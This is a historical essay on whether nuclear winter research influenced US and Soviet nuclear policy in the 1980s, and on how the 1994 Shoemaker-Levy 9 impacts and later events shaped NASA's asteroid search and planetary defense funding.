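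Most of the TTAPS scientists suffered little professionally. The American Physical Society gave the group an award in 1985, Turco won a MacArthur fellowship the following year, and Toon was still publishing on nuclear winter more than three decades later. Sagan fared worse. In 1992 members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him, but many of them disliked his popular work in general, so nobody knows how much nuclear winter contributed. Two years later the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal for his popular work.

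## Did nuclear winter change nuclear policy in Washington or Moscow?

Leaders in Washington and Moscow knew about nuclear winter, but nobody has shown that either government changed its weapons, targets or war plans because of it. The fairly complete American records show mostly hearings, reports and a small research budget. The Soviet side is harder to judge. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, later said that the research had been a reason to act, but his statement is difficult to connect to any particular decision.

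### Hearings, reports and a small budget

| Date | What happened in Washington |
|---|---|
| September 1982 | Congress holds a hearing after Crutzen and Birks publish their work on smoke |
| Early 1983 | The Pentagon asks the National Academy of Sciences for a study |
| February 1984 | The president's science adviser asks for a national research plan |
| September 1984 | Congress holds hearings on nuclear winter |
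| March 1985 | The Pentagon sends Congress a report, and two House committees hold a joint hearing |
| October 1985 | A research programme shared by several agencies begins |
| March 1986 | The General Accounting Office publishes a review, and a second Pentagon report is due |
| March 1988 | A government panel publishes a study of the effects on farming |

The Pentagon commissioned the Academy's study months before Sagan's article in *Parade*, so the publicity cannot explain the study. Most of the other steps came after the article. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, credits the TTAPS group with drawing attention to the subject. Defence officials admitted that they had missed the problem. According to the National Security Archive, the defence secretary's adviser on nuclear weapons said that the Pentagon and scientists in general ought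 to be "a bit chagrined" at not realising what smoke could do.

Public attention brought little money for research. In fiscal 1985 the government spent $3.5 million on nuclear winter research, from existing budgets at the Defense and Energy departments and the National Science Foundation. The committee drafting the research plan considered up to $50 million in new money over five years, including as much as $10.5 million in the first. The administration approved $2 million for one year, again from existing budgets. Missile defence research received more than $2 billion that year. The new programme paid for research and did not affect what the military would do with its weapons.

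In 1985 Congress also called for joint studies of nuclear winter with the Soviet Union, but the president was free to ignore the request. The General Accounting Office quotes the provision, which expressed the "sense of the Congress" that the president "should propose" such studies during arms talks. Scouras and colleagues overstate this when they write that a law required the United States to hold talks about joint studies.

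*Review of SCOPE 28 Report on Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1988) came from CIRRPC, a committee of federal agencies that coordinated radiation research. Agricultural scientists working on it checked the farming chapters of SCOPE 28, an international review, by running growth models for maize and soybeans. They agreed that even a brief drop of 5 to 15°C could destroy crops or severely reduce harvests across the northern mid-latitudes. They also thought SCOPE 28 had given too little attention to fuel, fertiliser, irrigation and transport. Without these, food production might fall almost to zero even if the climate did not change.

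That last finding helped the case of officials who regarded nuclear winter as just one of many terrible effects of nuclear war. If a large war would end most farming anyway, the cold mattered most to countries that had not been bombed. The president's science adviser, William Graham, sent the study out with a letter saying that it did not endorse the international review's conclusions.

### Seventeen pages from the Pentagon

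In 1984 Congress told the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to evaluate what nuclear winter meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. His report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), was seventeen pages long, with six on policy. He accepted that a major war might cool at least the northern mid-latitudes but said that nobody could predict by how much. He wrote that the possibility would "only strengthen the basic imperative of U.S. national security policy", which was to prevent nuclear war, and he thought deterrence was still the way to do it.

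Senator William Cohen, who had asked for the report, doubted that seventeen pages were enough for the evaluation he wanted. George Keyworth, then the White House science adviser, called it "mostly mush". Congress ordered another report, due in March 1986. Leading senators found that one inadequate too, and the public still cannot read it.

Weinberger was right that the science was uncertain, as the Academy had also stressed. But in the preface he recalled earlier scares about the worldwide effects of nuclear war and said that the basic policy would have remained sound even if those effects had been "very widespread and very severe". By that reasoning, no discovery about smoke could have changed the policy. The officials who dealt with spray cans in 1975, by contrast, had said in advance what finding would lead them to act.

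He made a better argument against people who thought America could relax because nuclear winter would deter a Soviet attack. The United States could not be sure that Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter, or that they would expect every attack they might consider to cause it.

### An argument for missile defence

President Reagan took the idea seriously. He called nuclear winter "theoretically possible" in a private meeting in February 1984 with Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. A year later, Reagan reminded reporters of the cold summer that had followed the eruption of Tambora, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that.

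Sagan wanted governments to respond to nuclear winter by scrapping most of their weapons, but Reagan used it to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative. Weinberger argued in his report that any arms cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon would leave enough weapons to severely damage the climate. He added that even a single layer of defence might do more good than such cuts, because it would destroy warheads before they could start fires.

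Weinberger was probably right about the cuts. The United States was then proposing to cut each side's ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, still far above Sagan's range of 500 to 2,000. The case for missile defence was weaker. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and the system stopped 90 per cent of them, 1,000 would still get through, and Sagan thought that might be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

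An American shield also would not have stopped American warheads from setting fire to Soviet cities, and the smoke would have spread over the United States. Sharing the technology with Moscow could in principle have solved this problem, and Reagan offered to do so, but Gorbachev did not believe he would.

### Targets and weapons

An official on the planning staff of the Joint Chiefs, who head the American armed services, told the General Accounting Office that the military had not issued or planned any new guidance because of nuclear winter. Planners counted only the immediate blast damage when they assessed what a nuclear weapon would do to a target.

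The planners therefore left out fire altogether, although it had caused much of the destruction at Hiroshima, and without estimates of fire they could not estimate smoke. By the late 1980s the physicist Harold Brode had developed models that could predict fire damage for war plans. The military rejected them, partly because of the cost but mainly because blast alone already achieved the damage that the plans called for.

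Weinberger listed several trends that might reduce the danger to the climate. Over about twenty years the United States had cut the number of its nuclear weapons by some 30 per cent and their total explosive power by nearly three quarters. It was also replacing large, inaccurate weapons with smaller, more accurate ones. But he acknowledged that these policies had begun before anyone was investigating climatic effects, so nuclear winter cannot have caused them.

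He also said that the United States did not target civilian populations. The General Accounting Office pointed out that this left open how many military and industrial targets were in or near cities. An attack on those targets would burn a city just as an attack on its population would.

A serious effort to reduce the number of weapons in American war plans began in the late 1980s, but nothing in the published documents links it to nuclear winter. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had found that the plans assigned many targets far more warheads than necessary, and the end of the Cold War soon removed many of the targets.

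Civil defence did not change either. In 1985 a consulting firm warned the Pentagon that moving people from cities to the countryside might not improve their long-term chances of survival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, responsible for evacuation plans, said it would wait for better science.

Officials also might not have disarmed even if they had fully accepted the theory. Jeremiah Gertler, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, thought in 1985 that even an unproven theory had consequences for policy. He suggested avoiding strikes on cities that would burn easily and using smaller weapons or warheads that exploded underground. He also thought that before ordering a strike, a president should have an estimate of how much it would harm the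 United States itself.

These ideas might have reduced the smoke, but some of them required new weapons. Sagan had expected the threshold to be an argument for disarmament, but others worried that if both sides believed in a definite threshold, an aggressor might strike first with slightly fewer weapons and hope that the victim would be afraid to retaliate.

### What Soviet leaders heard

In December 1984, American intelligence agencies predicted that nuclear winter research would not by itself change Soviet nuclear weapons policy. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) gives two reasons: the evidence was not yet convincing and, more importantly, Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own forces in response. Three months later, Weinberger's report made much the same point about Moscow, so each government could point to the other's inaction.

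The analysts thought Soviet leaders had reason to worry. Prevailing winds would carry smoke from burning American and European cities over the Soviet Union sooner than smoke from Soviet cities would reach America. But accepting the theory would have undermined Soviet plans, which relied on striking early and on a massive scale. The analysts therefore expected officials to demand a standard of proof so high that scientists probably could not meet it. They suggested that a large increase in emergency food stocks might be an early sign that the leadership was taking the danger seriously. Leon Goure, an American specialist on the Soviet Union, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign of any effect on Soviet strategy or civil defence.

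This evidence is limited. The analysts said they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed. They were also writing before Gorbachev took office, so their forecast may have been right only about the old leadership.

Gorbachev had people around him who knew the research. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, became one of his main scientific advisers. Velikhov led a committee of Soviet scientists that campaigned against nuclear war. He had discussed nuclear winter publicly with Sagan's group in 1983 and edited a Soviet book on it, *The Night After*.

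But Velikhov's best-documented advice was about nuclear testing and missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, credits him and his colleagues with encouraging Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests in 1985 and with arguing that the Soviet Union did not need to build its own version of Reagan's missile defence. Velikhov could easily have told Gorbachev about nuclear winter, but that does not show it affected a decision.

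Gorbachev's testimony is the strongest evidence that nuclear winter changed nuclear policy. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he recalled that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and said that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". According to some accounts of Sagan's life, Gorbachev also told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence.

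Both statements came after the main decisions, and neither includes an example of a decision that nuclear winter changed. A remark about a famous American may also have been partly a courtesy. But Gorbachev had no obvious need to credit American scientists in 2000, and there is little reason to doubt that the research impressed him.

While Soviet officials abroad were presenting nuclear winter as a proven fact, the government was less keen for its own citizens to hear about it. Vladimir Brodsky, a doctor, belonged to the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group that publicised nuclear winter as a danger to people on both sides. The authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him, according to Knoblauch's (2014) review of an article by the historian Paul Rubinson. Soviet officials seem to have welcomed the idea of nuclear winter as an argument against American weapons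 but not against their own.

### Did the KGB invent nuclear winter?

The Soviet Union ran a large, well-documented propaganda campaign about nuclear winter, but the KGB, its intelligence service, did not invent the idea. American intelligence described an organised effort to persuade Western scientists, and through them the Western public, that the American arsenal was too large. Soviet scientists admitted privately that their results were uncertain but kept presenting the most severe ones in public. Goure studied their publications in detail in 1985 and concluded that they had contributed no independent data and had adopted the worst cases from Western papers.

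The claim that the KGB created the theory became widely known through Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected to the United States in 2000. In Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* (2008), he said that the KGB had made up the theory to stop NATO from putting Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *The Kremlin's pipe dream*, part of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2025 report on threats from Russia, presents the story as fact and gives no source.

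Goure's findings are evidence against this story, because Soviet scientists could hardly have planted results they were copying. Weinberger, who had good reason to expose a Soviet plot, also traced the idea to the West. American scientists had begun discussing dust in the atmosphere after a 1980 proposal that a giant impact had killed the dinosaurs. *Ambio*, a Swedish journal, then commissioned the article that became Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke. According to the CIA, Soviet research on nuclear winter began only in 1983 and took its ideas, data and models almost entirely from the United States.

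The protests against the Pershing missiles also began too early to support the Estonian agency's claim that the nuclear winter theory created "fertile ground" for them. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, eight months before Crutzen and Birks published their paper. The largest West German protests took place on 22 October 1983, a week before Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*. The missiles began to arrive in November 1983 despite the protests.

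The KGB may still have helped to spread the theory once Western scientists had published it, but that would not be evidence for or against it. The Livermore laboratory's internal study is much better evidence of whether the theory is correct than anything Soviet spokesmen said.

The Estonian agency also reported that Russia was planning to revive the subject in 2025 to discourage Americans from supporting Ukraine. The plan supposedly involved the veteran broadcaster Vladimir Pozner, televised discussions with Americans, podcasts and YouTube, and the planners hoped to include well-known American science communicators. Estonia has good reason to watch Russian propaganda closely, but the agency did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot check how far the plan went.

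### Where the historians disagree

Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the most detailed history of the controversy, concludes that nuclear winter was plausible but had little effect on policy. Rubinson, in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, sees a larger effect. He argues that the idea let scientists and protesters in both countries challenge what their governments told them about nuclear war, and that it had more influence in the Soviet Union, where some leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. He includes it among the many things that helped end the Cold War.

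Badash and Rubinson disagree less than it first appears, because Badash looks mainly for changes in what governments did, while much of Rubinson's evidence concerns debate and dissent. Brodsky's trial, for example, shows that a peace campaigner with an argument about the climate could alarm the Soviet authorities, but not that they changed a missile programme as a result. Knoblauch is right that activism over nuclear winter "truly challenged Soviet policy", but the Soviet government could withstand that challenge without changing its policy.

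The main disagreement is over whether nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev. Scouras and colleagues, who reviewed the policy literature as well as the science, found "no definitive evidence" that it had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. They call it particularly speculative to say that it was a major factor in ending the Cold War. But definitive evidence is a high standard for claims about private motives. Rubinson's more limited claim, that nuclear winter gave Gorbachev one more reason to do what he already had other reasons to do, could be true even if the records contain little evidence of it.

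### The treaty on medium-range missiles

The first candidate for a 1980s arms agreement influenced by nuclear winter is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

Nuclear winter could not have influenced the main US proposal, because Reagan suggested eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before anyone had published a paper on smoke from nuclear war. The General Accounting Office found little evidence that nuclear winter had helped to restart arms talks in 1985. Gorbachev's decision to negotiate about these missiles separately came in February 1987, late enough for nuclear winter to have influenced it. He had insisted for months that any deal must also limit Reagan's missile defence.

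The research could plausibly have reached Gorbachev through Velikhov, but the advice that mattered most in February 1987 was about missile defence. Velikhov and other scientists had argued that the Soviet Union could overcome an American shield cheaply. If the shield would not work, Moscow did not need to hold up a treaty because of it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, made a similar case at a public forum in Moscow two weeks before the decision.

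Gorbachev's later statements confirm that he cared about nuclear winter, but other motives explain this treaty better. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, and in his memoirs he compared it to a pistol held to the country's head. The arms race was expensive and the Soviet economy was doing badly. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 had also shown him what radiation from a single damaged reactor could do.

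Leaders also didn't need a climate model to decide that nobody could win a nuclear war. Leonid Brezhnev had said in 1981 that starting one in the hope of victory would be suicide, and Reagan had been saying since April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After* before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The film did not mention the climate, and his diary entry is better evidence that popular communication affected a leader than any we have for nuclear winter.

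The treaty's contents are perhaps the best reason for doubt. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, but these carried only about 4 per cent of their nuclear warheads, and the treaty let them keep the warheads. Tens of thousands of weapons remained, many times the number that Sagan thought could cause a nuclear winter. A leader worried mainly about smoke would have gained very little from the treaty, except as a first step.

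Gorbachev's more ambitious proposals fit his later account better. In January 1986 he called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons by 2000, and that October he and Reagan discussed something close to it at a summit in Reykjavik, Iceland. Nuclear winter may well have made such a radical aim seem more reasonable to him. But the talks broke down over missile defence, which Reagan's administration had presented as its own answer to nuclear winter.

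Warnings about nuclear winter contributed little to the INF Treaty. Without Sagan's campaign, Reagan would still have made his offer, and Gorbachev would still have had strong military and economic reasons to accept it.

### Official interest returns

The United Nations remained interested in nuclear winter after the treaty, and in 1988 an international group of experts completed a study for it on the climatic effects of nuclear war (United Nations 1988). The General Assembly had requested the study in December 1986, when the scientific argument was already turning towards milder cooling. After the Cold War ended, governments lost interest for most of two decades, even after Toon and Robock's work on India and Pakistan revived the research.

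The US Congress returned to the subject in its defence act for fiscal 2021, which ordered a National Academies study of the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere. The agency in charge had still not issued a contract by June 2022, and the Academies did not publish their report until 2025. Scouras and colleagues thought the order reflected the concern of a few members more than that of Congress as a whole.

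In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up the new scientific panel that is due to report in 2027, and gave it a broader task. The panel is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, at every scale from local to global. Secretary-General António Guterres announced its members in July 2025.

Russia, Britain and France voted against creating the panel. The Estonian agency reported soon afterwards that Moscow was planning to frighten Americans with nuclear winter. If so, Russia's vote is a little surprising, but Russian officials may have wanted to use the subject without having independent scientists examine what Russia's own weapons would do.

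## Did a comet striking Jupiter create planetary defense?

Scientists and a few politicians had already spent years preparing a search for asteroids and comets that could hit Earth when fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994. Millions of people watched this planet-scale disaster on television, whereas nobody has ever seen a nuclear winter. The comet won the attention of Congress, and many accounts trace planetary defense, the effort to find threatening objects and prepare to deflect them, to that week. But NASA took another four years to commit itself to a search, and most of the money came after 2010, largely for other reasons.

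### What existed before the comet

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay with far more iridium, a metal common in asteroids, than ordinary rock contains. The following year the geologist Eugene Shoemaker chaired a NASA workshop on the danger of future impacts, but it had little effect.

On 23 March 1989, an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed close to Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics cited the near miss in a 1990 position paper, *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth*. The institute estimated that more than a thousand Earth-crossing asteroids at least half a mile wide were still undiscovered, and it urged the United States and the Soviet Union to lead a search together.

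The engineers found an ally in George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who soon became chairman of the House science committee. The committee asked NASA for two studies, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, credits Brown's leadership for the request in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (1999). Morrison chaired the workshop on finding asteroids, which published its report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. The name came from an Arthur C. Clarke novel in which governments start a search called Spaceguard after an asteroid devastates northern Italy.

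At the time, astronomers were finding a few near-Earth asteroids a month, so a nearly complete census of the large ones would have taken several centuries. Morrison's group designed a network that could find up to a thousand a month and finish the census in about 25 years, but nobody built it. It would have needed six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, costing about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*.

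Brown's committee held a hearing on the report on 24 March 1993. Brown admitted that members new to the subject tended to be sceptical, since an asteroid had never killed any of their constituents, but said that pressure from Congress might push the administration to act. More than a year before the impacts, the search already had a name, a design, a cost estimate and a sponsor in Congress, but not the money to carry it out.

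### A week of impacts

Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy photographed the comet from Palomar Mountain in California the week of the hearing. Jupiter's gravity had torn it apart the year before, leaving a line of fragments, 21 by NASA's count, some more than half a mile wide. Astronomers soon calculated that the fragments would hit Jupiter in July 1994, so they had about a year to prepare.

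The fragments struck from 16 to 22 July, just beyond the edge of the planet as seen from Earth, so only the Galileo spacecraft, on its way to Jupiter, had a direct view. But Jupiter turns once every ten hours and soon brought each impact site into view. The impacts left dark scars in the clouds, the largest about as wide as the Earth, which amateurs could see with small telescopes. Scientists working with the Hubble Space Telescope, which astronauts had repaired the previous December, held at least one press conference a day to show the new pictures.

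Eugene Shoemaker calculated at the time that the largest fragment struck with the force of six million megatons of TNT, according to Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress*. That is 240 times the explosive power of all the world's nuclear weapons at their peak. Estimates of the fragments' sizes and energy varied a good deal.

Most people had not read the Spaceguard report, and the comet showed them what an impact could do. It did not show that Earth was in more danger than scientists had thought. Jupiter is much larger than Earth, and its gravity pulls in far more debris. Landis and colleagues count ten more objects that observers have since seen hitting it. Anyone who had read the report therefore learned little about the odds from the comet.

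### Congress acts within days, and NASA within years

Brown's committee approved a new instruction to NASA while fragments of the comet were still hitting Jupiter. NASA was to work with the Defense Department and other countries to catalogue within ten years, as far as practicable, every comet and asteroid more than a kilometre wide whose path crossed Earth's orbit. It also had to send Congress a plan by February 1995.

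The link to the comet is well documented. In *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, written for NASA the following year, Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues described the instruction as "reflecting widespread public interest" in the impacts. But they also mentioned the 1993 hearing, and the committee could act so quickly only because Morrison's group had already worked out what to search for.

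The House passed the bill containing the instruction, but it never became law. NASA still asked Shoemaker to lead a group to write the plan. The group estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre, of which astronomers had found about 7 per cent. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on the search. At that rate, astronomers would find only about a quarter of the objects in ten years and would not reach 90 per cent until around the middle of the twenty-first century.

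Shoemaker's plan was much cheaper than the one from 1992, because the Air Force had paid to develop better electronic detectors that made smaller telescopes sufficient. It would cost $24 million over five years and needed two dedicated telescopes with mirrors about two metres wide, one already under construction, plus one or two smaller existing telescopes. Without substantial help from the Air Force and other countries, the group expected to find only 60 to 70 per cent of the objects within ten years and 90 per cent within fifteen.

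NASA sent the report to Congress in 1995 with a cover letter that "effectively rejected" its recommendations, Morrison recalled in *NEO News* (2000). The agency could have afforded the plan, whose first-year cost of $4.3 million would have been about 0.03 per cent of its budget. But the House instruction had no legal force and came with no funding, so NASA would have had to take the money from something else. Brown had also lost the chairmanship after the Republicans won the House in November 1994.

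Supporters kept asking for a faster search. Shoemaker testified again in early 1997, and the House backed the idea in another bill. In March 1998 a false alarm about an asteroid put the subject back in the news. On 21 May Carl Pilcher, a senior NASA science official, told a House subcommittee that the agency was "committed to achieving the goal" of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre within ten years. NASA also set up an office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California to coordinate the search.

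*Asteroids: Perils and Opportunities* (Cherry 1998), an internal NASA memo on the hearing, helps explain why the agency had changed its mind. Pilcher testified that the search budget had doubled to $3 million a year and that NASA was following all of Shoemaker's recommendations except the new two-metre telescope, because upgrades to existing telescopes could do the job. NASA could therefore accept the goal affordably, without building anything large. The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, still thought NASA was spending too little. He complained that it could find $50 million for a satellite the vice president wanted, to send back pictures of the Earth, but not a few million to look for asteroids.

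NASA itself adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the large objects; the 1994 instruction had passed only the House. Landis and colleagues, like NASA, nevertheless write that Congress directed the agency to do this in 1998. If a change in policy means a new budget or programme, it came in 1998, not in the week the comet struck.

### How the first search reached its goal

Most of the early discoveries came from LINEAR, a project that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with one-metre telescopes in New Mexico. In the first half of 2000 it found 41 of the 53 large asteroids discovered. By the end of June astronomers knew of 410 in total, and Morrison announced that the search was about half complete.

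Alan Harris, an astronomer at JPL, replied that the second half would take much longer. As a search goes on, fewer asteroids are left to find, so the same telescopes make fewer discoveries each year. In the simplest model, the number still undiscovered falls exponentially:

N(t) = N₀e^(−t/T)

N₀ is the number undiscovered at the start, and T is N₀ divided by the number found per year. Harris assumed that there were 900 large asteroids, that 550 of them were undiscovered in mid-1999, and that 90 were being found each year, which makes T about 6.1 years. To reach 90 per cent, the number undiscovered had to fall from 550 to 90, which takes 6.1 × ln(550/90), or about 11 years.

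Harris calculated T as 8 years, apparently because of an arithmetic error, and predicted that the search would finish in 2015. With T at 6.1 years, the same figures give mid-2010. NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two and a half years after its deadline. The mid-2010 estimate is close partly by luck, because the model leaves out both the improvements in telescopes and the difficulty of finding the last few objects.

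The goal also became easier to reach because there were fewer large asteroids than astronomers had thought. At the 1998 hearing, the astronomer Clark Chapman said astronomers had found 245 of an estimated 2,000, or 12 per cent. If the total was about 900, they had already found 27 per cent.

### The comet, the congressman and the films

The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* makes the strongest claim for the comet, arguing that without it the search would have developed "far more slowly, if at all". "Far more slowly" is plausible. The 1992 report had produced no new programme in the two years before the impacts, and the comet gave the House an occasion to set a deadline. The comet also influenced the Air Force, where a study team under Lindley Johnson had been trying to interest its superiors in tracking asteroids. According to NASA, once astronomers knew the comet would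 hit Jupiter, Johnson's work became a major part of an Air Force study of its future in space. Johnson later became NASA's first planetary defense officer.

Without the comet, a cheap search with borrowed telescopes would probably still have started, perhaps a few years later. Congress had asked for studies and held a hearing without being prompted by the comet. Lowell Observatory in Arizona began its own search project in 1993, and the Air Force was developing the new detectors for other purposes.

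The advocates mattered more than the comet. They had the plan ready when the public became interested, and they were still asking for it in 1998, long after the scars on Jupiter had faded. If the comet had struck in 1984, before anyone had designed a search and before Brown had taken up the cause, it might not have led to a programme. Shoemaker co-discovered the comet and also led the group that wrote NASA's plan, so it is hard to separate the effect of the impact from that of the campaign.

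The two 1998 films about asteroid and comet impacts came too late to get much credit for NASA's response that year. *Deep Impact*, about a comet, opened in the United States on 8 May, less than two weeks before Pilcher's testimony, and by then NASA had already doubled the search budget. *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, opened on 1 July and could not have influenced the commitment in May. Morrison's account of why NASA responded mentions the false alarm and several television documentaries, but neither film.

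*Deep Impact* may have made the hearing more newsworthy. In his testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), Chapman told the members that a comet as large as the one in the film was so rare that it was "nothing to worry about", and that they should worry about objects roughly a mile wide. Scientific American describes the films as Hollywood's response to Shoemaker-Levy 9. If so, they helped keep the comet in the public mind, although they probably had little effect of their own on policy.

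### A goal without money

Once the search for large objects was going well, its supporters turned to smaller ones. An asteroid a few hundred metres wide would not endanger civilisation, but it could destroy a city or devastate a small country, and asteroids of that size are far more common than larger ones. The House returned to the subject in October 2002, after several asteroids had passed close to Earth that year. In the hearing's charter, included in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), the House Committee on Science asked how far below a kilometre in width the search should extend and what that would cost.

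The following July, Schmitt, Shoemaker, Levy and colleagues (2003), in *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects*, asked for at least $20 million a year instead of $3.5 million. The signers included two of the comet's discoverers, the former astronaut and senator Harrison Schmitt, and Bruce Joel Rubin, co-writer of *Deep Impact*. They called Shoemaker-Levy 9 "a shot across our bow" and said it had exploded with the energy of a billion megatons, more than 160 times Eugene Shoemaker's figure for the largest fragment. In 2004 AIAA also called for substantially more funding and a search for objects down to about 100 metres.

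Congress adopted the advocates' goal in 2005 but did not provide the money to meet it. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act required NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide within fifteen years and, unlike the 1994 instruction, it was law. For the next five years NASA usually spent less than $4 million a year on the search. Dreier (2019) notes in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that this was less than the travel budget for staff at NASA headquarters.

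The new search was also much harder, and the old telescopes that had found the large asteroids cheaply were not enough. A 140-metre asteroid has about one fiftieth of the surface area of a one-kilometre asteroid, since (1,000/140)² is 51, so it reflects about one fiftieth as much sunlight if the two are equally reflective and equally far away. A telescope can therefore see it only when it is roughly seven times closer to Earth. Some asteroids also spend decades in parts of their orbits that are hard to see from the ground, often close to the Sun in the sky.

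*Defending Planet Earth* (National Research Council, 2010) reviewed both goals. It found that the administration had not requested the money to meet the goal set in 2005, and that Congress had not provided it (Clark, 2010, *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate*). With ten years left, NASA had little chance of meeting the deadline.

### Why the money finally came

| Fiscal year | NASA spending on near-Earth objects | What was happening |
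|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about $1 million | Shoemaker's group writes its plan |
| 1998 | $3 million | NASA adopts the one-kilometre goal |
| 2002 | $3.5 million | Astronomers have found over 600 large objects |
| 2009 | $3.7 million | The 140-metre goal is four years old |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | NASA plans to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | NASA plans to capture a small asteroid |
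| 2019 | about $150 million | NASA is building a spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | NASA is building a space telescope to find asteroids |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but the comet and the 1998 films still had little to do with most of the increase. Spending stayed below $4 million for more than a decade after the impacts, then grew roughly eightyfold between 2009 and 2024.

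Dreier, who follows space policy for the Planetary Society, a space exploration advocacy group, credits the 2010 report with laying the groundwork but gives more weight to NASA's plans for astronauts. In 2010 President Obama cancelled a programme to return to the Moon and told NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025. NASA needed to find a suitable one, so it asked for $20.8 million for the search in fiscal 2011. It got $7.8 million that year and $20.4 million the next. For fiscal 2014, it proposed using a robotic spacecraft to capture a small asteroid and move it close to the Moon, and it asked to double the search budget again.

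Between those two increases, on 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded roughly 30 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke windows across the region and injured more than a thousand people, mostly through flying glass. No one had detected the asteroid beforehand. Dreier points out that the White House had settled on $40 million for the 2014 budget before the explosion. The explosion therefore cannot explain the request, although The Space Review presents the larger budget as a response to it.

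The Chelyabinsk explosion may have helped keep the money in place. NASA's plans had shown the budget falling back to about $20 million from 2015, but it stayed at $40 million and then rose. Congress also approved the 2014 increase after the explosion. But NASA was still planning to capture an asteroid in those years, so Chelyabinsk was not the only reason to keep searching.

In January 2016 NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which issues warnings and leads the government's planning for an impact. In *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg say the office followed Chelyabinsk and reflected growing concern about impacts. NASA's inspector general had criticised the management of the asteroid programme in 2014 and recommended a more formal structure, which explains the new office more directly.

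The next large increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a NASA spacecraft designed to crash into an asteroid and change its course. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects that local interests were the main reason, because the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland would manage the mission and had no other planetary spacecraft lined up. On 26 September 2022 DART hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of almost twelve hours by 33 minutes, more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

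A shortage of jobs in Maryland has little to do with a comet hitting Jupiter. Still, these later opportunities would have been less useful if NASA had not already had a search programme, a goal set in law and people ready to spend the money. The comet helped bring about the search programme, and through it perhaps the other two.

### The search today

Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those found is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Progress towards the 2005 goal has been much slower. In 2023 Landis and colleagues estimated that more than 60 per cent of 140-metre objects remained undiscovered, and the known share has since risen to somewhat under half.

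NASA is relying on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to find most of the rest. Asteroids absorb sunlight and radiate the energy as heat, so an infrared telescope can find dark ones that reflect little light. NEO Surveyor's designers first proposed it as a science mission, but NASA passed it over in a funding competition that began in 2014 and later revived it as a planetary defense project. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, which former astronauts helped to found, announced that it would pay for a similar telescope with donations and launch it in 2018, but it could not raise enough money.

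NEO Surveyor will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape*. In October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the telescope's sunshade was ready. Landis and colleagues expect that NEO Surveyor, with large ground-based telescopes, could complete the search within a decade of launch. NASA would then meet the 2005 goal in the late 2030s, nearly twenty years late.

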